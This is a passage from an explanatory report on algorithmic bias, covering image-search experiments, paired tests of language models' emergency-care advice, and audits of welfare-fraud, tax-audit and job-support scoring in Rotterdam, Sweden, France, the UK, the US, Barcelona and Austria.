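This is also the only one of these experiments that followed participants beyond a single session. Straight after the searches and again three days later, they took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words, in this case men with science and women with liberal arts. In the first test, people who had searched for pictures showed a stronger association than the control group, but the difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After three days, only the picture group still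 differed from the control group. Psychologists dispute the reliability of such tests, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. They did not repeat the direct ratings after three days, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on the weaker measure.

### Politicians and a sense of belonging

*The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports two newer experiments on what voters believe about parliaments. In these, 304 Americans and 303 British people had to spend at least 20 seconds looking at a page of image results for their own lower house. The page showed either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for every woman. On average, participants who saw the balanced page estimated women's share of seats almost exactly right, while those who saw the skewed page underestimated it by about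 11 percentage points.

These participants had given an estimate before seeing the pictures, which might have influenced their second answer. Rohrbach and colleagues dropped that first question in an experiment with 781 Americans and again found a gap of about 11 points. Pages with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their numbers by a similar amount.

People who gave lower estimates also tended to think women were less likely to win elections, but this part of the effect was small, at 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to 5 in the first experiment. It is also less certain, because the researchers could randomly assign the pages people saw but not the estimates they gave. Something else about people who gave low estimates could have influenced their view of women's chances.

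The researchers deliberately made the skewed pages extreme. When they collected real Google results for parliaments in 56 countries, women made up about 29% of the people pictured for lower or single chambers, slightly more than women's average share of parliamentary seats worldwide. An ordinary search would therefore usually produce a much less skewed page than those in the experiment.

Image search results may also influence how viewers see their own prospects. Metaxa and colleagues showed people results for an occupation with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the viewer's own race and gender. An average across all viewers could therefore hide a stronger reaction among the people the results leave out.

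*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* describes an online experiment in which 2,197 people rated how harmful examples of image results were. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups tended to rate the examples as more harmful, but those from marginalised racial groups did not show a similar pattern.

### From one session to years of searching

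The argument that small effects build up over time draws on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television gradually changes how viewers see the world. Kay and colleagues suggest that search results might work the same way, and Vlasceanu and Amodio raise a similar possibility. This is reasonable, since people search far more often in daily life than in any experiment. But brief effects may not add up, because each could fade before the next search, or people could stop reacting to pictures they have seen many times.

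Participants in Kay and colleagues' study already had a fairly accurate idea of who did each job before they saw the altered pages. Differences in women's actual share of each occupation explained about 72% of the variation in participants' estimates of that share. The match would probably have been worse if years of skewed search results had badly distorted their beliefs. However, the figure would still be high if people ranked the occupations correctly but underestimated women's share of all of them.

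It is also uncertain how often people see skewed results. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that researchers have mostly chosen the queries themselves and concentrated on narrow categories such as occupations. Someone who rarely searches for "engineer" will rarely see Google's pictures of engineers, even if those pictures are very skewed.

A direct test of long-term effects would change the mix of pictures in volunteers' real searches for several months, leave a control group's results alone, and measure beliefs some weeks after the changes stopped. Until someone runs such a test, the experiments best support conclusions about decisions people make soon after searching, such as when an employer looks up an unfamiliar job and then shortlists applicants. They are less informative about a girl who gradually gives up on engineering after years of seeing male engineers, though the harm to her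 could be greater.

The immediate effect has held up in repeated experiments, but the original researchers ran most of the repeats. Guilbeault and colleagues had obtained consistent results in an earlier study without a control group. Rohrbach and colleagues provide a more independent test, but they studied a different subject and measured different beliefs, so their work is not an exact replication. They also disclosed that they had changed some measures and left out some hypotheses from the plan they registered in advance.

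### One medical case in two versions

A paired test of a language model resembles the experiment with fictitious résumés. The researcher writes a case, makes a copy that differs only in the patient's group, and asks the model the same question about each. The table shows an invented pair of cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Man, 45, with a high income | Man, 45, with a low income |
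| Symptoms | Sudden severe headache for three hours, no injury | The same |
| Measurements | Blood pressure 150/90, normal temperature | The same |
| Question | Which test, if any, should the doctor order next? | The same |

The two patients have the same age, sex, symptoms and measurements. If the model recommends a brain scan more often for the man with a high income, the difference must come from the word "high" or "low", unless it is due to chance.

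A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a gap between two versions may be due to chance. Suppose the researcher submits each version 100 times, and the model recommends a scan in 62 answers to the first and 50 to the second. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is not convincing. With 1,000 answers to each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so a 12-point gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

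Differing base rates affect comparisons of error rates but not this design, because both versions describe the same illness. Researchers can detect unequal treatment without knowing the correct diagnosis or having the model's code or training data.

### Emergency cases with 32 patient descriptions

Mahmud Omar and other researchers used this method in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

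*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper that summarises the results, reports that all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ groups, recommendations for mental health assessment were inflated by a factor of about six or seven. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. The differences remained after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, and neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported them.

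The bias sometimes meant more care. These models recommended more urgent or invasive treatment for Black patients, whereas the cost-trained hospital score gave them too little priority. More treatment can also do harm, since an unnecessary procedure carries risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract from a physical illness. The difference in imaging is closer to the familiar pattern of richer patients getting more care.

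False medical claims in the text that language models learn from are one possible cause of biased advice. *Same child, different risk* cites research by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about race. A paired test can detect the effect of such claims on advice but cannot trace a recommendation back to the text that caused it.

### Whether newer models do better

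Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked. They submitted each case once with each of 32 patient labels and once with no label, and asked the same four questions each time. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's group at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and seemed to vary more on several measures.

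The unlabelled case helps show where a gap comes from. If a model recommends a scan for 60% of rich patients and 40% of poor ones, the gap alone does not show whether the label "rich" raises the rate or the label "poor" lowers it. If the model recommends a scan for 58% of patients whose income is not given, most of the gap comes from how it treats poor patients.

Results from one model may not apply to another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on several medical tasks. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. When asked to invent patients for medical teaching, Baichuan was more likely than the other two to include too few people from ethnic minorities. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected the results more often than education did. Hospitals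 should therefore test each model on the tasks they plan to use it for.

Companies have released more capable models since GPT-5. It is unclear whether these give more consistent advice, but the earlier results are a reason to test them.

### What paired tests miss

Patients with the same symptoms sometimes need different advice. A homeless patient may have nowhere to recover and no easy way to return for a check, so a doctor might reasonably keep them in hospital longer than a patient with a home. Some illnesses are also more common in one group than another. It is harder to find a medical reason for giving rich patients more scans than poor patients with the same symptoms. To separate justified differences from unjustified ones, researchers need doctors to judge what each version of a case requires.

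The wording of a test can influence its result. "Homeless" and "staying with friends after losing his flat" may describe the same man, but a model could respond to them differently. A blunt label at the start of a short case may also seem more important than it would in a long medical record, where a patient's circumstances often appear only through an address or a missed appointment. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. They created 100 artificial cases of dizziness and varied both the amount of clinical detail and the description of the patient, which makes it possible to check whether a model relies less on a patient's group when it has more medical information.

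A more serious weakness is that paired tests hold the medical facts constant, so they cannot detect bias in how those facts were recorded. A pass shows only that the changed words do not affect the model's output. The hospital score trained on costs did not use race, so it would have passed a test that changed only the patient's race. A language model that reads real medical records could have a similar bias if one group's records contain fewer tests and diagnoses.

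Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, describe EquityGuard, a method that compares a model's answers across clinical scenarios to find unequal treatment before a hospital starts using the model. They also recommend checking predictions against patients' actual outcomes after deployment. Both checks are needed because comparing paired cases can isolate the effect of a label, and checking outcomes can also reveal errors caused by incomplete records.

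None of these paired tests observed a decision about a real patient. A doctor might reject a strange recommendation for a psychiatric assessment, or might accept it because the department is busy and the explanation sounds plausible. To measure the harm, a hospital would have to record the model's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome.

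## Welfare-fraud and tax-audit scores tested on government data

Governments keep records of whom they investigated and what they found. Journalists and researchers have obtained parts of these records in several countries, though rarely the same parts. In Rotterdam, reporters had a working fraud model but not the results of the investigations behind it. In Sweden, reporters had data on people the system had flagged but not the model. Researchers studying American tax audits had nearly everything, including audits of randomly chosen people, which let them trace why Black taxpayers were audited more often.

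### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk score to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The city built the model with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model scored each of about 30,000 recipients between 0 and 1, and officials investigated those with the highest scores, on average 1,000 people. Some only had to produce documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

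Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model and published the results with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. It had sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had handed over a trained model. The city also released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance reports. It refused to share the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of each input. The file containing the charts turned out to include the individual records. Most municipalities disclose far less, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

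The records covered about 12,700 people and contained no names. They also lacked the labels, which recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, so reporters could not see who had broken the rules. The labels counted violations whether or not they were deliberate, so the "fraud" score also predicted honest mistakes.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' impressions, some of them about a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions about their characteristics. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

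The closest stand-ins for ethnicity that the reporters found were about 20 inputs describing language. They included how well a person spoke Dutch, whether they had passed the language requirement for welfare recipients, and which of 265 languages they spoke. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official advisory body, considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. But language is an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity. Turkish speakers were under-represented among people with high scores, and the city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

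### Changing a claimant's traits

Lighthouse Reports used two tests, and in both it counted a score as high if it was in the top tenth of scores in the training data. The first test compared real groups, such as parents and people without children. For the second, the reporters made two copies of all the records that differed in only one trait and ran both through the model, as in the paired tests of language models. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

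| Comparison | Test | How many times as likely to have a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Traits changed | 2.2 |
| Language requirement not passed and passed | Real groups | Almost 2 |
| Language requirement not passed and passed 720 days ago | Traits changed | More than 1.5 |
| Woman and man | Traits changed | 1.25 |
| Financial difficulties and none | Real groups | More than 2 |
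| Migrant mother and single Dutch man | Several traits changed | More than 5 |

The two tests can give quite different results. Parents' share of the high scores was 1.7 times their share of the whole data set. But when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, and changed nothing else, the share of people with high scores was only 1.09 times the usual level. Most of the gap therefore came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship. The whole gap affects claimants, but a city that wants to fix the model needs to know which inputs cause it.

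Age mattered most. By itself it could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them mean little. The reporters also ran the tests on artificial records, with mostly similar results. A more serious limit is that they could not calculate error rates without the labels. The tests show that the model gave people higher risk scores for poor Dutch, but not whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often.

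The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means 1.5 times that rate, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected would have had violations, and investigations of the other 68 would have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is somewhat too harsh if the city's figure is right, but a small gain in accuracy is a weak justification for profiling people by language.

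Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias. The code contained a check for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some inputs could bias the results. By then, a scandal over childcare benefits had made risk profiling a national issue. Rotterdam said it was designing a replacement but declined to share details. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model of its own.

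### How a model learns where officials looked

Rotterdam trained its model only on people whom officials had already investigated. Some had been chosen at random, and others because of anonymous tips, campaigns aimed at a particular group (such as young men in one neighbourhood), or the risk score itself. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The data included only 52 people under 27, the group the model scored as the highest risk, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

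An invented example shows how selective labels can skew a model's predictions. Two districts, North and South, have 1,000 claimants each, and 10% of claims in each contain an error. In the first year, officials make 100 checks in each district. In North they check only people named in tips, who are more likely to have an error, while in South they check people at random. The model's data include where people live but not why officials checked them.

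| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error each year | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| First-year checks | 100, after tips | 100, at random |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Second-year checks, chosen by the model | 200 | 0 |
| Errors found | 20 | 0 |
| Recorded error rate after two years | 20% (60 of 300) | 10% (10 of 100) |

After the first year, the recorded error rates are 40% and 10%, so the model assigns all 200 of the next year's checks to North. Without tips, officials find errors at the ordinary rate of 10%. North's recorded rate falls to 20%, which is still twice South's. If the same thing happens every year, North's rate will get closer to 10% without ever reaching it, and the model will never assign a check to South. Each year, officials will check 180 people in North whose claims are correct.

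Checking more people in one district would not bias this model if officials had chosen people at random within each district. If they checked 400 random people in North and 100 in South, they would find errors in 10% of those checked in each district. But if a developer counted unchecked people as having no error, the recorded rates would be 4% in North (40 of 1,000) and 1% in South (10 of 1,000), a fourfold gap caused entirely by the difference in the number of checks.

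The remedy for biased selection is to keep checking some people at random in every group and to record why officials chose each case. Rotterdam made some checks at random but mixed them with the others, so the reporters could not tell them apart. There is good reason to suspect that the city's model learned from biased selection, but the data do not show which groups this affected.

### Sweden's checks on parents

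Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, pays parents who stay home with a sick child. It receives nearly five million applications a year from about 900,000 parents and usually relies on what they report. The agency had reason to check some claims, because it estimated that abuse of the benefit costs taxpayers about 800 million kronor a year, roughly 9% of the 8.6 billion kronor it paid out in 2024 (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

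Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* investigated how a Swedish welfare agency chose which applicants to check for fraud. They went to court twice during the investigation. They obtained unpublished data on thousands of applicants flagged by the agency's model, and found that the model discriminated against women, migrants, people with low incomes and people without a university education. The agency had continued to use such systems despite objections from its own data protection officer.

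Access to the Swedish system was almost the reverse of access in Rotterdam. The agency refused to reveal how the model worked, so the reporters could not change an applicant's traits and see how the result changed. BABL AI's *Swedish Welfare Agency’s AI System Faces Accusations of Discrimination and Bias* reports that they applied six statistical measures of fairness to aggregate data from Sweden's Inspectorate for Social Security. These included demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, and predictive parity, which requires flags to be equally reliable in each group.

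Because such measures conflict when base rates differ, failing one of the six would be weak evidence of bias. Unequal selection rates may reflect a real difference in how often errors occur in each group. A failure of predictive parity is harder to justify, because it means that investigators found errors less often among the people flagged in one group than among those flagged in another. This suggests that the system flagged people in the first group on weaker evidence of risk, though differences in how risk is spread within groups can have a similar effect.

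The inspectorate warned in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency dismissed the inspectorate's analysis as lacking merit. In November 2024, Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025 and that the agency has since suspended the model.

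### France's family-benefit score

CNAF, the national fund that pays French family and housing benefits, also scores households to decide whom to check for wrong payments. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of earlier versions of the scoring algorithm and published an analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor area raised a household's score, as did working while receiving a disability benefit.

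Source code of this kind is strong evidence of what a score penalises, because anyone can calculate how much each characteristic adds. It does not show how many people in each group were checked or how often the checks found an error. CNAF has defended its score as a way to find incorrect payments, which it says are more common in benefits that depend on a changing income. That may well be true, but only poor people qualify for those benefits, so the burden of checks falls on them.

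In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop use of the score. The case's progress since then is unclear.

### What the United Kingdom has disclosed

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a machine-learning model to flag requests that might be fraudulent for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes. New claimants normally wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The department's own fairness analysis of the model, dated February 2024 and released that year under freedom-of-information law, found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

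The department removed the details of which groups fared worse, arguing that this information could help fraudsters. It had not tested for differences by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. It said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff made the final decision. Outsiders cannot judge that claim without knowing the size of the differences, which matters more than their statistical significance because even a trivial gap is significant in a large enough data set.

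In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or disability. The department replied that it did not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", so it gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

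Less than a month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to help choose Universal Credit claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation. In a Targeted Case Review, officials check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. They may find an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. If a model selects 1,000 claims for review and staff pass 30 of them to fraud investigators, the model has referred nobody directly, but it has influenced who was referred.

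The word "directly" therefore leaves out the stage at which a biased model would have much of its effect. A claimant may also find a review burdensome even if nobody suspects fraud. The department could answer Spencer's question for the model being trialled by publishing the number of claims it selects from each group, the share of reviews that find an error, and the number that lead to an investigation.

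Human review may not correct a biased selection. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and to look for familiar patterns of fraud. Even an examiner who judges every case perfectly can clear people the model wrongly selected but cannot find errors made by people it did not select.

### Estimating race in American tax records

The most complete test of a government's selection system examined the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The research team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS showed team members how it selected returns, on condition that they did not publish details that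 could help people avoid an audit.

Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so people who owe no tax receive a payment. In 2014 the maximum was $6,143 for a family with three or more children. Most audits of claimants take place by post, and about two thirds begin before the IRS pays the refund. A family may therefore wait months for money it needs, and lose it entirely if it does not send the right documents.

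The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name is five times as common among Black people as among others. Their surname is three times as common, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. Together, these multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 30, from 0.136 (12 to 88) to about 4.1, which is a probability of 80%. The method assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. This is not strictly true, but the estimates matched reasonably well with the race that people in North Carolina had given when they registered to vote.

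The next step was to turn these probabilities into audit rates. Let b be the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited them and 0 if it did not. The first method gives each person a weight of b:

audit rate for Black taxpayers = (sum of b × Y) / (sum of b)

For the non-Black audit rate, each taxpayer's weight is 1 − b. Someone with an 80% probability of being Black therefore counts with a weight of 0.8 in the Black rate and 0.2 in the non-Black rate, which mixes the two groups and makes the gap look too small. The second method fits a straight line, Y = α + βb, and uses the slope β as the gap. This tends to exaggerate the gap because, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher b are audited somewhat more often, perhaps due to lower incomes.

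The researchers checked whether each method overstated or understated the gap, using about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to the North Carolina records. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9, and the second gave a ratio of 4.7.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap was between Black claimants and other claimants. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap was largest for unmarried men who claimed dependants, at more than four percentage points. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was 0.1 to 0.2 points.

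### Why the choice of target mattered

The IRS selected about three quarters of its audits of credit claimants with the Dependent Database, an automated system that did not use race. It was meant to find people who claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to. Suppose Gail wrongly claims a child and receives $4,000 too much in credits, while Hal hides most of his business profits, underpays his tax by $15,000 and also receives a $2,000 credit he should not have. A system that looks for wrongly paid credits would audit Gail first, but one that looks for all unpaid tax would start with Hal.

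To test whether this choice caused the racial gap, the researchers needed to know how much people owed, whether or not the IRS had suspected them. Ordinary audits could not show this because of selective labels. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line for research, and the researchers used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They simulated auditing the credit claimants in this sample at the same rate as the IRS actually did, but selected them using different targets. They ranked people first by the true amounts found in the random audits, which no agency could know in advance, and then by a model's predictions.

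| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

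Changing what the model predicted reversed the racial gap in audit rates. Selecting returns by predicted credit overclaims gave Black claimants an audit rate 2.6 times that of others, close to the actual ratio. Selecting them by predicted total underpayment gave Black claimants about a quarter of the rate of others, and the selected returns contained more unpaid tax.

The reason is that the two groups tended to make different errors. The random audits found wrongly claimed dependants on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. The rules may explain part of this difference, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Very large amounts of hidden business income were about twice as common among other claimants. Credits are capped, so the largest underpayments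 mostly come from business owners who hide income.

The problem resembles that of the hospital score, which predicted cost instead of the need hospitals wanted to measure. Credit overclaims, by contrast, are a real form of non-compliance, and a government may choose to pursue them. But Congress did not require the IRS to put them ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency was free to choose differently.

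Prediction errors widened the gap, which would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96 if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits. Part of the remaining gap may come from incomplete records. The agency uses birth records to check whether taxpayers are related to the children they claim, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A father whose name is missing may therefore appear ineligible for the credit.

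Pursuing total underpayment would cost more per audit. The IRS spent an average of $369.70 auditing a credit claimant with a substantial business and $23.09 auditing other claimants. The new target would raise the share of audits that involve such businesses from 3% to 93%. If the number of audits stayed the same, total costs would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But their simulation leaves out some things a tax agency must consider, such as how well audits deter other people and how much of the tax the agency can collect.

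### What the tax agency changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote that the agency did not consider race in choosing audits but was deeply concerned by the study's findings. In a September letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the agency said its internal work had confirmed the general findings (IRS 2023). It promised to substantially cut mail audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and planned to try two other ways of selecting claimants to audit.

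Reducing the number of audits harms fewer people but does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved audits of every group, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants. The gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviewed the IRS's changes. The IRS had introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and significantly reduced audits of people claiming the credit. It had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents. This reduced the gaps considerably, especially for mothers, but details of Black and Hispanic fathers were still missing more often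 than those of white fathers.

One of the two pilots began in August 2024 and used machine learning to look for false business expenses, as the study had suggested. The other would test a machine-learning model against the Dependent Database. The inspector general found that the IRS could not judge whether it had succeeded in reducing the racial gap because it had set no measurable goal. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It is unclear what the pilots found or how large the gap is now.

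### When higher error rates justify more checks

Agencies often argue that a good score will select more people from some groups because those groups make more incorrect claims. IRS managers told the inspector general that they aimed to choose taxpayers solely by their risk of non-compliance. The argument is sound if errors really are much more common in one group, since equal selection rates would then waste checks. But past investigations are poor evidence of how error rates differ between groups, as the North and South example shows.

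The agency could estimate how common errors are in each group by checking a random sample of claims, with equal thoroughness for every group. It should record the amount of each error, whether it looked deliberate, and whether the claimant had received too much or too little. It could then compare each group's share of checks with its share of errors, calculate false positive rates for each group, and see whether people with the same score had errors equally often across groups.

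The samples need to be fairly large. If an agency checks 1,000 people in each of two groups and finds error rates near 20%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three percentage points. For a smaller group, the agency would have to do extra checks or combine several years of results.

The American data allow a version of this test, and the results support the defence only in part. Black claimants did overclaim credits more often, and a perfect search for the largest overclaims would have audited them at 1.9 times the rate of others, but the actual ratio was at least 2.9. Differences in overclaiming can therefore justify some of the gap, if credits were the right target, but not all of it. Rotterdam could have run a similar test on its random checks if it had kept them separate, and Sweden and the United Kingdom could do so with random samples of their own.

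Even when error rates really do differ between groups, an agency must still decide how to respond. Rotterdam argued that finding changes in people's circumstances early spares them larger debts later. That is a good reason for a quick phone call but a weaker one for a home visit. People with irregular pay or complicated families have more to report, and so more chances to make a mistake. The IRS acknowledged in its 2023 letter that relying too heavily on audits to fix basic errors can stop eligible people from receiving credits, and it proposed helping them file correctly.

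## Scores that ration job support and housing

Unlike fraud and audit scores, systems that distribute job support or housing mainly harm the people they don't select, and agencies may keep no record of those people.

### Barcelona's shortlists

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers among registered jobseekers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this service using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

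The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist from these and sends it to the employer, who makes the final decision. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do, which search words they use, which candidates are missing from the results or why someone was rejected.

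Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates look less fair when broken down by kind of job.

| Type of vacancy | Share of women shortlisted | Share of men shortlisted | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
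| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. A hypothetical example shows how equal overall rates can hide such a gap.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Low-paid jobs | 96 of 800 shortlisted (12%) | 72 of 600 shortlisted (12%) |
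| Mid-paid jobs | 24 of 400 shortlisted (6%) | 48 of 600 shortlisted (8%) |
| All jobs | 120 of 1,200 shortlisted (10%) | 120 of 1,200 shortlisted (10%) |

For mid-paid jobs, the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. The overall rates are equal because more of the women are candidates for low-paid jobs, where everyone has a better chance. Similarly, in Barcelona, the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors.

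The real case differs from the example because it showed overall parity in hiring but gaps in shortlisting. Employers may have offset some of the agency's bias. The hiring figures may also be incomplete, since Barcelona Activa does not systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist.

Other groups fared worse. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's active labour force but were absent from the data at every stage. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

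The audit cannot show what caused these gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so some of the men may have been better suited to the jobs. Sex was missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. TalentClue's vendor did not reveal how the platform matches and ranks people, even to the agency, so the audit could not separate the software's effect from the analysts' choices.

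The result for non-binary candidates is particularly uncertain because the data included only 285 of them. Ten were shortlisted, a rate of 3.51%, compared with 11.89% for men. At the men's rate, about 34 would have been shortlisted. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be quite different.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring and a record of each analyst's search terms.

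### Austria's three tiers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to score jobseekers. According to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, the idea arose around 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work. The agency piloted the system from late 2018 and intended to make it compulsory for advisers in January 2021.

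The model estimated each person's chance of finding work from their age group, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, past employment, local labour market and time registered with the agency. It calculated a short-term chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months and a long-term chance of working at least 180 days in the next 24 months. People with a short-term chance above 66% went into the top tier and would get less support, because the agency expected them to find work anyway. Those with a long-term chance below 25% went into the bottom tier. Everyone else went into the middle tier, which would get the most support.

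Accounts differ on how much support people in the bottom tier would have lost. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) states that the agency would have sent them to outside providers and given them none of its own support measures. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that they could still have used 90–95% of the measures, but not expensive specialised training.

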